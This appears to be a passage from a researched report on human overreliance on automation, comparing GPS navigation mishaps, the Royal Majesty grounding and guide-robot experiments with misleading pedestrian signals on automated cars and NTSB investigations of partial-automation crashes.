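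Individual news reports can also provide little evidence that navigation caused a crash. In June 2026 a car went into a stream in Bursa, Turkey, and its 19-year-old driver was hurt. Yeni Akit's headline, *Navigasyona çok güvenmeyin! Ölümden döndü* (2026), begins "Don't trust navigation too much!" But it is only alleged that the navigation gave wrong directions, and wrong directions alone would not explain why the car went out of control.

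### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The best-documented case is that of the cruise liner Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket Island in 1995 on its way from Bermuda to Boston, with 1,509 people on board. Lee and See use it as an example of misuse. US investigators took testimony from the crew and tested the equipment, and the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) sets out what the officers could have noticed and when. The crew had programmed the route themselves, so the machine's error was in the ship's position, not its route.

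About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna began to come loose. Investigators could not determine why, but someone may have tripped over it or damaged it during maintenance. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known one using its heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current, which pushed the ship west at about half a nautical mile an hour. The ship ran aground about 33 hours later (Lee and See give 24), about 17 nautical miles from its intended track.

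The receiver gave only a weak warning. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark, because they expected a faulty receiver to send no position at all.

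Another alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot also used dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed sensors, so once the receiver had lost the satellite signal, the two positions were almost identical and both were wrong. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier GPS faults, so the officers had learned to rely on it and took its silence to mean that all was well.

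On the last evening, they had several chances to discover the error.

| Time on 10 June | What there was to notice | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | A buoy on the radar where they expected the first marker of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer assumed it was the right one without identifying it by eye |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, which the lookouts reported | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
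| By 21:45 | No sign of the second marker buoy | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water straight ahead, which a lookout reported | The second officer again did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship swerved suddenly | The second officer took over the steering, but the ship ran aground five minutes later |

The first mistake is the easiest to understand. The buoy probably marked a wreck well to the west, but by coincidence it appeared when and where the chief officer expected the other one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it clearly. The red lights should have caused more alarm, because they were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from there. The second officer's false report about the second buoy is an example of the strong form of automation bias. He later explained that he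 had "checked the GPS and was on track".

The captain was more careful. He visited the bridge, asked repeatedly about the buoys, and looked at both the chart and the map on the radar screen. But the officers had plotted the chart positions from the GPS, and the radar map also used the GPS, so both showed the same wrong position. His only independent evidence was the answers he got about the buoys, which were also wrong.

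The officers could easily have checked the GPS position properly. The ship had a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The officers already went to the chart room every hour to copy down the GPS position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart, but the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. In the earlier rule for when to check a robot's guidance, C, the effort of checking, would be close to zero here.

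The depth alarm was a second easy safeguard. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship. On this voyage they had left it at zero, the setting for harbours, which keeps it from sounding all the time there. At the usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the officers' overreliance, poor training and the design of the equipment as parts of the probable cause. It also suggested that the officers had stopped checking because the GPS had worked well for more than three years. That record was a good reason to trust the GPS on an ordinary day, but a much weaker one once there were unexpected lights and no sign of a buoy that should have been there.

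### The bridge over Snow Creek

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when Google Maps allegedly directed him over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. According to Schoenbaum (2023), in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*, his Jeep fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, where he drowned, and state troopers said there were no barriers or warning signs.

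It was dark and raining, and the driver did not know the local roads, according to *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement by his family's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky. The site also had no lighting, according to the family's complaint, quoted in Law&Crime's *Washed out 'Bridge to Nowhere' on Google Maps route*.

His widow sued Google and the alleged owners of the private road for negligence in September 2023. Her lawyers released a message that a local resident had sent Google two years before the accident. It said "The bridge over Snow Creek washed away several years ago" and asked Google to correct the map (WCNC Charlotte, 2023). Google replied by email in November 2020 that it was reviewing the suggestion. The complaint alleges that the map still showed a passable road in April 2023, almost seven months after the death. Google expressed sympathy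 and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

If these claims are accurate, Paxson relied on a machine that was wrong, but he probably did not overrely on it, because a driver on an unlit road in the rain has little reason to suspect that the road ends. He might have stopped in time if he had driven slowly enough to stop within the reach of his headlights. WCNC Charlotte found that a rival service, MapQuest, showed a gap where the bridge had been, so comparing maps could also have warned him, but hardly anyone does that for a drive home.

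However, the family's own lawyers say that other motorists "narrowly escaped the same fate", which would mean that some drivers noticed the gap in time. The lawyers do not say in their statement whether those drivers came in daylight or better weather.

The neighbours had known about the bridge for years, but strangers got no warning from the map or the road itself. The county and the state transport department said they had no authority to repair a private road. Community members put up concrete barricades after Paxson died. A barricade protects drivers whatever map they use, and gives drivers who trust the map something to check it against.

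### Everyday driving

Drivers seem much less obedient in ordinary driving than in these cases, judging by two studies that Lin and colleagues summarise. In 2010, Hipp and colleagues compared several navigation systems on the same route. They found, among other weaknesses, that the systems lacked information about the kinds of road a driver preferred and did not detect when a driver left the route on purpose. The second weakness matters only if drivers sometimes do this.

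In 2012 Brown and Laurier observed drivers and interviewed them about their daily use of GPS. They described five sources of "normal trouble": entering the destination, the choice of route, errors in maps and sensors, the timing of instructions, and the inflexibility of the device. Drivers wanted more say in the route. An instruction that comes too late or is based on an outdated map is useful only to someone who can work out what it must mean, so drivers have to interpret instructions as well as follow them.

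Neither finding shows how often drivers reject a suggested route, and that rate would be hard to interpret. A driver can sensibly ignore the device on the way to work, where they may know a better way, and follow every instruction in an unfamiliar city, where the device almost certainly has better information. Following a random half of all instructions would give the driver a more moderate rejection rate but make their journeys worse.

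The everyday problems overlap only partly with the disasters. Devices that couldn't cope with deliberate detours were a major annoyance in ordinary driving, but Lin and colleagues found no disasters caused by this. This makes sense because a driver who has left the route on purpose is already using their own judgement.

Giving drivers more choice of route can even be dangerous if they lack information about the options. A Canadian couple driving through rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which took them onto a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The option's name described the length of the route but not the condition of the road.

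On most journeys, drivers can reasonably follow a GPS route without checking it much. A wrong turn usually wastes a few minutes, which is less time than they would spend studying a map before every junction. Lin and colleagues add that navigation devices have probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency services or keeping them from getting lost, though news reports seldom mention those people.

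### Attention and memory

Drivers have to look at the road to check directions against it. In a 2009 simulator experiment by Kun and colleagues, also summarised by Lin and colleagues, navigation devices with graphical displays distracted drivers. Jensen and colleagues compared forms of guidance in real traffic in 2010. Drivers preferred voice and screen together, but the combination did not significantly reduce distraction. Medenica and colleagues had more success reducing distraction in 2011 by using augmented reality to put directions in the driver's view, so distraction depends partly on where the directions appear.

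An onlooker cannot tell whether a driver who passes a warning sign missed it or discounted it, as with people who walk past an exit sign. A display nearer the driver's line of sight would help a driver who missed the sign while looking at the screen. It might hurt a driver who read the sign but believed the device instead, because it could make the directions more prominent than the sign.

Navigation aids may also impair people's memory for their surroundings and their sense of direction. Gardony and colleagues (2013) found evidence of this in a simulated environment and attribute it to divided attention. If they are right, people remember less of a guided journey because they paid less attention to it, and GPS need not damage their ability to find their way. Someone who switched the device off and paid attention could still learn the route.

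Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In 2008, Leshed and colleagues used ethnographic methods to examine how drivers use GPS in everyday settings. Lin and colleagues cite this study for the finding that these drivers are disengaged from their surroundings, although its title mentions both engagement and disengagement. In 2005, Aporta and Higgs argued that GPS had alienated many Inuit hunters from wayfinding skills that their people had depended on for thousands of years. This claim of long-term skill loss is more serious than Gardony and colleagues' result can support. It is also hard to separate the effect of GPS on a community from the effects of other changes happening at the same time.

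Even a temporary loss of attention matters if the device then fails. A driver who has not noticed the last few turns may not be able to retrace them, and has fewer landmarks for judging the next instruction. Visitors are the most likely to be in this position, and they also started with the least local knowledge.

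## How far does the GPS comparison carry over to robots?

The comparison explains fairly well why people start following a robot, since directions from a machine are usually right and following them is easier than planning a route. It is worse at explaining why people keep following a robot that has just got lost, because drivers have had years of mostly good directions from GPS and a visitor meeting a guide robot has no such experience with it. The comparison also leaves out the robot's body, which seems to affect how many people follow. Direct evidence is scarce. In the closest experiment, 12 people steered a small robot through taped mazes while its screen recommended a path. They followed about 93 per cent of its directions, though this figure overstates how obedient they were.

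### Who has made the comparison

After the staged fire at Georgia Tech in 2016, journalists and readers brought up GPS for different purposes. Gizmodo warned that guide robots must be reliable, citing news stories about drivers who follow GPS into rivers. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* pointed out that people are now used to following GPS directions down unlikely roads, and its writer wondered how the experiment would have turned out ten years earlier.

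In a comment on Bruce Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a reader called Paul used GPS to defend the participants. Another reader had called it illogical to expect a robot that fails on a calm day to do the same job well in an emergency. Paul replied that navigation systems get some directions wrong and others right, so a robot might do the same. But he thought the participants followed the robot mainly because people in emergencies concentrate on following the guide and lose sight of the larger goal.

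Robotics researchers have mostly not made the GPS comparison. Nikolaidis and colleagues, who ran the table-turning experiment, do not discuss navigation devices. They contrast their task with driving, because a driver who hears that there is an obstacle ahead can look for it, while the person at the table could not check whether the robot knew the best way to turn it. Other writers on overtrust compare guide robots with self-driving cars, which steer for the driver instead of giving advice.

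According to 홍, the University of California, Merced, team that ran the 2026 virtual fire offers a social explanation. Extreme stress narrows what people see and consider, and strengthens their instinct to rely on others. That instinct becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Few drivers think of a navigation device that way.

### Steering a robot through a taped maze

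Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012), in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, call car navigation the closest analogy to their work, and they designed their experiment to resemble it. Each of the 12 participants drove a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, with a PlayStation gamepad while walking beside it. The mazes were networks of one-way paths taped onto tarpaulins ten feet square. Participants started in the centre and had to get back there as quickly as possible, and the payment scheme rewarded speed. A tablet on the robot showed the recommended path as a green line, which participants were free to ignore.

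Participants thought the robot was working out the route. They watched it "scan" the maze with a camera that did not work, while an experimenter sent the directions from a laptop. The mazes were simple enough to solve without help, so anyone who looked ahead could spot bad advice.

After a practice run, each person did four more. On the first and last, the robot recommended the shortest route. On one of the middle runs, it recommended a longer route. On the other, it led the person into a dead end or an endless loop, then recalculated and showed a short, correct route. Half of the participants got the longer route first, and half got the dead end or loop first.

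All but two people readily followed the robot on the first run, and most rated their trust in it above 7 out of 10. Over the whole experiment, participants ignored 38 of 514 directions, or about 7 per cent. Mason and colleagues point out that their procedure kept this number low, because when someone left the recommended path, the experimenter changed the remaining directions to suit their new position. Someone who left a ten-step route at the third step and then followed the new directions back would be counted as refusing only once, although they had abandoned most of the original route.

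The 93 per cent figure also includes cases where people were right to follow the robot, which recommended the best route on half of the runs. It therefore measures reliance rather than overreliance.

The dead-end run is more informative. Among the participants who met it straight after the good first run, all but one faithfully followed the robot. The researchers had expected the long route to be harder to recognise as bad advice, yet most people on it tried to cut a corner or find another way. The researchers' notes suggested that participants reacted differently because the dead-end route began by heading towards the centre, where they wanted to go, while the long route began by heading away from it. People seem to have judged the advice by whether its first steps pointed the right way. A driver who judged a GPS route this way would question a detour that began by heading away from the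 destination, but not a short cut that ended at a missing bridge.

Trust dipped on the two bad runs and refusals became more common, but neither change was statistically significant. By the end, most participants said they trusted the robot more than before, though nobody gave it 10 out of 10 after the last run, as several had after the first.

Two participants went wrong by not following the robot. One took a wrong turn and blamed the robot, which had been recommending the most efficient route. Another recognised the maze on the last run and immediately took the long route the robot had shown them earlier, although the robot would now have recommended a shorter one. People can evidently keep following bad advice after the robot stops giving it, if they remember the route.

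Mason and colleagues conclude that participants generally trusted the robot's directions more than their own judgement. Convenience would also explain much of this behaviour, because a bad direction wasted only a little time and, as the researchers say, letting the robot lead was generally easier than looking ahead. Some participants suspected a trick, and one said he thought the researchers had programmed the robot to be wrong.

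A more serious limit is that no participants received the same directions on a tablet without a robot. Participants steered the robot themselves, so it was more like a car with a navigation screen than a guide. The experiment is good evidence that people treat a robot much as they treat a GPS device when it does the same job, but it can't show what changes when the robot leads the way or talks.

### What drivers and people following robots have in common

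A navigation device tells a driver to turn left but seldom explains why, and the robot in the staged fire only pointed. The two cases are most alike in that some people assumed the machine had a good reason.

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers on the staged fire, said in a statement from the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to believe robots would never make mistakes. The GPS comparison gives reason to doubt that people need to believe this to rely on a robot. Drivers keep using their devices even though they complain about wrong directions, and people in the taped mazes followed most directions even after seeing the robot fail.

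Following the guidance also takes little effort in both cases. On most drives, bad guidance delays drivers by only a few minutes, so they can develop a sensible habit of not checking it. In a fire, where far more is at stake, the same habit is dangerous. The comparison may explain why someone follows a robot past an exit sign, but it does not make doing so reasonable.

Danger might also change how people decide. *The Development of Overtrust* contrasts the staged fire, where people followed a faulty robot, with earlier virtual experiments, where people were in no danger and did not follow one. It suggests that people may trust a robot more when their health depends on it, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. But the staged fire differed from the virtual experiments in many other ways. In the online mazes, people were less likely to stay with a failed robot when their lives in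 the game were at risk than when they could only lose money. The GPS disasters cannot show how danger affects trust, because many of those drivers did not know they were in danger until it was too late.

Navigation aids seem to weaken people's attention to their surroundings, but whether robots do the same is less certain. The evacuation experiments recorded which way people went but not what they remembered of the building. Someone who has to keep a moving robot in view may well notice less than a driver, who has to watch the road.

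### A long record and a first meeting

The likeness is weakest when it comes to the machine's record. Suppose that beforehand a person considers every possible failure rate equally likely. After n trips with k failures, a standard formula gives the chance that the next trip will fail:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

A driver whose device has given one bad route in 198 should put the chance of the next being bad at 2 ÷ 200, or 1 per cent. A visitor who has followed a guide robot once, and got lost, should put the chance of getting lost again at 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. Paul's defence therefore works much better for the driver than for the visitor.

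However, few people are that open-minded when they meet a robot. A visitor may assume that nobody would put a useless robot in a public building, or may judge it by other machines that work well. If these assumptions make them as confident as 97 good tours would, the bad tour raises their estimate only to 2 ÷ 100, or 2 per cent. The visitor then behaves like an experienced driver, even though this robot has no such record of good tours.

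Engadget's idea about habit is one possible explanation for this borrowed confidence. Researchers could test it by checking whether frequent GPS users follow robots more readily than other people do. Mason and colleagues asked participants about their experience with navigation systems but report no result for it. They did find that older participants had less trust in robots in general (a correlation of −0.61). A habit learned from recent technology could explain this, but so could many other differences between generations, and the sample was tiny.

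A first meeting could also make people more cautious. Engadget's writer recalled that people had to learn to trust GPS, and that it took a while to let a Roomba clean the flat because it seemed only to bounce off the walls. Axios' *Robot designers are bowing to their bots' botness* (2018) observes that people already have an idea of how cars should drive, but not of how a small delivery robot should behave on the pavement. Without one, they may expect too much or too little of the robot. Long use does not guarantee good judgement, since the officers of the Royal Majesty had relied on a GPS that worked well for more than three years.

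Inexperience therefore probably makes people's reliance less accurate without always increasing it. None of these experiments compared newcomers with people who had used the same robot for months. The staged fire does suggest that the timing of a robot's errors matters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as writing that only errors during the emergency itself stopped people from following the robot. Drivers know their device's faults mostly from memory, and in the staged fire, remembering an earlier error had little visible effect.

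### A guide that moves

A driver following GPS has to find each turning and steer into it, which gives the driver a chance to notice that the "road" is a railway line. A person following a robot only has to keep it in sight, which should make overreliance more likely. However, the person can see some of the robot's mistakes, such as going round in a circle.

A robot can also delay people or get in their way. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may wait for the robot, or for some sign of it, before they start to leave, and that they may crowd around it or stop it from moving. A handheld navigation device creates no such delay. In the staged fire, the two people who stood beside the robot at the dark room may have been waiting for it to move on.

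There is a little evidence on whether a robot's physical presence matters. *Virtual reality check* compared people guided by a real robot, a robot in virtual reality and a robot on an ordinary screen. At first, people followed the real robot about 1.2 metres more closely than the one on the screen, though this may partly reflect how hard it is to judge space on a screen. Trust ratings averaged 84 for the real robot, 82 for the one on the screen and 79 for the virtual one. These differences were not significant, but the study was so small that it had only about a one in six chance of detecting a difference of that size. All three robots led the way, so the comparison does not show whether people rely more on a robot that leads than on a device that only gives directions.

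### A machine that seems like a companion

People readily describe a robot as if it had wishes. After HERB told participants in the table-turning experiment which way to turn, one of them said that "he wanted to be in control". David Sirkin, a Stanford researcher, told Axios that when a car behaves like a person in a few ways, people start to expect it to do so all the time. Someone who thinks of a guide robot this way may assume it would smell the smoke and turn back, as a human guide would.

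This should make overreliance more likely, and the Merced experiment supports that, since more people followed the humanlike robot into danger than the plainer one. But the experiment didn't compare either robot with a navigation device. A human voice made a bodiless quiz assistant more persuasive than text did, and navigation devices can have human voices too, so the difference between robots and navigation devices is one of degree.

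*Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which people picked bricks of different values in the company of a humanoid robot. At the start, two bricks had the highest possible value, but the player could see only one of them. When the robot indicated the hidden brick, players chose it about 30 per cent of the time, even though the visible one was certain to be a best choice. The researchers attributed this to overtrust, or possibly to a wish to be kind to the robot. The hidden brick was worth just as much, so the players lost nothing, and judged by the outcome they did not rely on the robot too much. However, they took a risk with no prospect of gain, which few drivers would probably do out of kindness to a navigation device.

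A student project at University College London, which its author describes on Robohub (2016), suggests that people may trust an expressive, communicative robot assistant more even if it makes mistakes, and may lie to it to avoid hurting its feelings. In a more recent brain study, Ayaz and colleagues found instead that people became more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it made mistakes, especially if it was expressive. A humanlike manner may therefore increase reliance when people first meet a robot and reduce it once they notice a mistake, but neither study measured whether people would follow the robot out of a building.

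### What happens after a refusal

People following a robot can refuse its directions, just as drivers can ignore a GPS route. A driver who does so usually gets a new route within seconds, but someone who walks away from a guide robot may lose its help altogether. That gives people a reason to stay with the robot despite having doubts, which should make overreliance on it more likely.

Mason and colleagues' robot adjusted its directions when participants ignored them, as a GPS device does, so participants lost very little by refusing. The researchers suspect that people would have trusted the robot much less if they had not been allowed to ignore it, but they did not test this. Even if the researchers are right, people might not have relied on the robot less, because someone without an alternative may follow a robot they distrust. Testing this would require two robots that give the same bad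 advice, only one of which keeps helping people who refuse it.

When a driver turns away from a flooded road, the GPS recalculates the route without indicating that the old one was bad, so its failure is easy to forget. The robot in the Merced experiment acknowledged its two wrong turns, but most people still followed it.

### The route and the sentence

The line on a navigation screen and the instruction to turn left both come from the route the device has calculated, so they describe its plan even when they are unclear or badly timed. A robot's statements can be less closely tied to what controls it. Nikolaidis and colleagues wrote HERB's sentences by hand, and the planning program determined when HERB said them. Each command corresponded to one way of turning the table, so it could not contradict the plan. "I think I know the best way of doing the task" had no such link, and HERB could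 have said it just as easily with a bad plan. Systems such as CoRI generate sentences from the planned movement, which ties the statements more closely to the plan but does not improve the plan.

The gap should make overreliance more likely when people treat what a robot says as evidence about its route. The simulated office evacuation partly tested this, and more people followed the robot when it falsely claimed to know the closest exit. The study did not compare that claim with one derived from a real map, so it is unclear whether people can tell the difference.

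GPS devices can mislead in a similar way when they label a route "fastest", because the label depends on the accuracy of the map. But the instruction "turn left" tells a driver only what the device recommends. A robot that says it knows the closest exit also gives the listener a reason to stop looking for another one.

### Where the comparison misleads

News stories about cars in rivers make blind obedience look typical of GPS users, but they leave out the ordinary journeys on which drivers follow good directions or ignore bad ones. They also encourage the view that the main problem is accuracy. Gizmodo drew that lesson for robots, and it is partly right, because a robot that never led anyone astray would cause no overreliance. But in the Merced experiment, the humanlike robot and the plainer one both led people into danger, and more people followed the humanlike one. An engineer who thought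 of a guide robot as a GPS device could easily overlook the effect of its appearance while improving its navigation.

The comparison is most useful for showing that people can follow a faulty robot without being foolish or in awe of it. Most people have followed a machine's directions without checking them, usually with good results. To find out how much a robot adds to that habit, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong directions in the same building, one group from a phone and the other from a robot that leads the way. None of the experiments described here did this.

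## What can go wrong on roads, in care and in the use of force?

A pedestrian can step in front of an automated car because its lights wrongly indicate that it will stop. In a 2020 simulator experiment, 19 of 53 people were on the road when the car went past the first time its lights were wrong, and five were the second time. US investigators have attributed some fatal crashes partly to drivers' overreliance on partial automation, but those drivers seem to have relied on the car to drive, not on anything it displayed about what it would do next. The evidence on home healthcare robots and on robots' advice about military targets comes from experiments in which nobody was in danger and people often sided with the robot.

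| Setting | Who is harmed | Time to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian facing a car's external display | The pedestrian | A few seconds | Simulator experiments |
| Driver of a partly automated car | People in other cars, as well as the driver | A few seconds, if the driver is watching the road | Real crashes |
| Patient with a healthcare robot at home | The patient | Usually minutes or hours | Online experiment with a video |
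| Operator deciding whether to fire | Civilians, among others | Varies; no limit in the experiment | Simulated strikes |

### A car that signals it will stop

Pedestrians often look for eye contact or a wave before they cross in front of a car, and an automated car may have no driver to give either. Engineers have therefore proposed external displays. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists light bands, projections on the road, sounds and vibrating devices. It cites studies in which such signals made pedestrians feel safer and trust the vehicle more. A Mercedes concept car projected a crosswalk onto the road, and another concept car displayed a smile on its grille.

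*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* points out that pedestrians who trust these displays too much may pay too little attention to how the vehicle is moving.

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) was among the first studies to test what happens when the display is wrong. Eighteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets walked along a pavement until a waste container blocked their way. A banknote lay in the road to give them an extra reason to step out. An automated car then approached from 39 metres away at 30 kilometres an hour. A green figure on its display meant that the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would not.

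Each person did this 12 times. Everyone obeyed the display whenever it was correct. For nine people, it was wrong on the ninth trial. Some of them saw the green figure on a car that kept going, and the others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped. All nine waited, so the display led nobody into danger. Those who saw the hand relied on it too much, since they stayed on the pavement in front of a stationary car, but they lost only a little time.

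This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers alternated the two errors and only four or five people faced the dangerous one. Even if a third of all pedestrians would step out in that situation, the chance that nobody in a group that small would do so is between one in eight and one in five.

Ratings of trust, safety and confidence dropped sharply on the ninth trial and recovered on the tenth. This drop is some evidence that the error did harm, though it comes from only nine people. Holländer and colleagues also report a statistically significant difference between the two groups in perceived safety and in confidence in the car. That difference is not evidence of harm, because the comparison covers all 12 trials and the group that saw the error gave the higher ratings (4.01 out of 5 for confidence, against 3.56).

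Seven of those nine said afterwards that the car had behaved as they expected, and none of them told the researchers that the display had made a mistake. They may have forgotten the error, or they may have been describing the car's behavior overall, which was normal 11 times out of 12.

### Nineteen people on the road

A larger experiment at the University of Leeds did lead people into simulated danger. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, used a room-sized simulator in which people could walk freely and see their own bodies. Sixty people each met an automated car 50 times on a narrow street. A bright white band of light on the car pulsed when the car was going to give way. Participants had read in the consent form that the light meant the car was giving way, and that a car without the light might or might not stop.

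For half of the participants, the light normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others one second after. On the 37th and 50th trials, the light came on but the car did not slow down. It was 38 metres away and travelling at 48 kilometres an hour, so people had just under three seconds before it reached them.

The researchers excluded seven people who repeatedly walked out in front of cars that were not stopping, since nobody would do that in real traffic. They report generally similar results when those people are included. The table shows how many of the remaining 53 were on the road when the car went past.

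| | Light normally came on before braking (28 people) | Light normally came on after braking (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 | 9 |
| Second false signal | 0 | 5 |

When the light stayed off and the car did not stop, these people were almost never on the road, so the light must have made them step out. Their movements fit this explanation. Nearly everyone walked to the kerb and stopped, and some then set off as soon as the light appeared. A few noticed in time that the car wasn't stopping and stepped back. Others were more than a metre into the road when the virtual car hit them.

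Before the first false signal, the participants had seen the light 18 times in the main trials, and the car had stopped every time. The formula used earlier for guide robots gives a 1 in 20 chance that the next signal after such a record will be wrong. A person could reasonably put the chance much lower, because carmakers presumably test their lights. But waiting to see whether the car slows down takes about a second, and a mistake could be fatal, so even a very small chance of error justifies the wait. This is a clear case of overreliance, because the participants could see the car's speed and about two thirds of them did not get caught on the road.

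Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 on the false signals. It rose again on the next trial but stayed slightly below its former level, especially among people used to the early light. Behaviour changed more than trust did. Both groups stepped out later than before, and only five people were on the road at the second false signal. People in the staged fire still followed a guide robot that had got lost, but its error had only delayed them. The pedestrians' first error nearly got them run over, in the same situation they later faced again.

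Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to cause more accidents than the late one, but at the second false signal it caused fewer. They suggest that people used to the early light had learned to wait and see whether the car was braking. The late light left less time to check. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and it is based on five people.

A display can also mislead a pedestrian when it is working correctly. A car may light up because it is going to stop for somebody else, or at a crossing further down the road, and a pedestrian who thinks the signal is meant for them may step out too soon. The risk probably grows on a busy street, where several cars signal to several people at once. Neither experiment tested this, because participants met one car at a time and had nothing else to attend to. Holländer and colleagues also warn that different manufacturers'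 displays could confuse people, and they want developers to agree on a common design.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

A partly automated car can also state its intentions to the driver, for example by drawing its path on a screen or announcing a lane change. A driver who sees the announcement and does not check the mirror is relying on the stated plan, while one who is reading messages on a phone is relying on the automation as a whole, whatever the screen shows. The crash findings concern the second kind of reliance.

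The clearest findings come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the Royal Majesty. Its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. BlueCruise steers, controls the speed and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but the NTSB explains that drivers remain responsible for watching the road and detecting hazards.

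In two crashes involving BlueCruise, neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered around the stopped vehicles, according to CNN (2026). The Philadelphia crash killed the drivers of the two stopped cars, while the Mustang's driver had minor injuries. The Mustang driver's reliance on BlueCruise therefore did the most harm to people who had never agreed to depend on it.

The NTSB said the San Antonio driver failed to respond because of "distraction, likely from the in-vehicle navigation system", and attributed that distraction to overreliance on the automation, Collision Repair Mag reports. The driver was probably looking at a route on the screen, but was not necessarily misled by it. The case resembles the GPS deaths in which the device distracted drivers, except that here the car kept steering while the driver looked away, which may have made looking away seem safe.

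An attentive driver could have avoided the stopped car in San Antonio. The NTSB describes a witness who changed lanes to get around it and then saw the crash in her rear-view mirror. Overreliance is therefore a fair description of the case, which also resembles an omission error.

The Philadelphia case is harder to interpret. The NTSB lists impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributes the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. The driver was also speeding. Somebody who is drunk and using a phone could easily hit a stopped car without any automation. BlueCruise may have made the driver more willing to use the phone, or kept an impaired driver in lane for longer than they could have managed alone, but we can't tell from the crash which, if either, happened.

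The investigators also criticised the car. Its monitoring system is supposed to detect distraction but missed glances away from the road. According to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*, such systems cannot tell a driver looking at the road from one holding a phone in front of their face. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and set the cruise control to 20 miles an hour above the speed limit. A driver who looks away several times without an alert may conclude that it is safe to do so, much as the ship's officers took the absence of an alarm to mean that their position was right.

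Liu and Hiraoka describe another misunderstanding that could contribute to crashes like these. Adaptive cruise control is meant to save the driver effort. Emergency braking is a separate system, and some versions of cruise control switch off at low speed. But because cruise control can slow a car down, a driver may assume that it will also brake in an emergency. A driver who confuses the two systems may judge accurately how smoothly the car follows traffic and still be wrong about what it will do when traffic has stopped.

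Liu and Hiraoka also discuss a fatal US crash in 2016, in which a partly automated car failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway in strong sunlight. The driver had held the steering wheel for only 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before the crash, and they infer that he overtrusted the system. That is plausible, but he might have known the risk and accepted it, and a record of where his hands were can't show which. With a hands-free system such as BlueCruise, taking hands off the wheel isn't a sign of overreliance, so investigators have to find out where the driver was looking.

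### Where the official cases stand

The NTSB adopted its findings on the Ford crashes on 31 March 2026. It can recommend changes but not order them, and it asked Ford, the Department of Transportation and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, for better driver monitoring, performance standards for partial automation, and rules requiring cars to record crash data. NHTSA's defects office had opened its own case on BlueCruise, according to WardsAuto.

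NHTSA has also been investigating Tesla, which calls its driver-assistance systems Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars with FSD. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Fourteen involved crashes, which injured 23 people. A preliminary evaluation can lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable safety risk. A year earlier, NHTSA had opened a similar inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility.

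More deaths followed in 2026. In June, NHTSA began investigating a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a crash that killed a man on the other side of the road. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deaths, which were listed in federal filings.

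The filings for these last crashes are partly redacted. The word "engaged" means only that the system was on, not that it caused the crash, that the driver was inattentive, or that an attentive driver could have prevented it. If a car suddenly swerves across a median, the driver may have less than a second to react, and the fault then lies with the automation, not with overreliance on it. The driver has more time if the car rolls towards a red light. Investigators need to know when the error became visible and what the driver was doing to tell such cases apart, which is why the NTSB's request for crash data matters.

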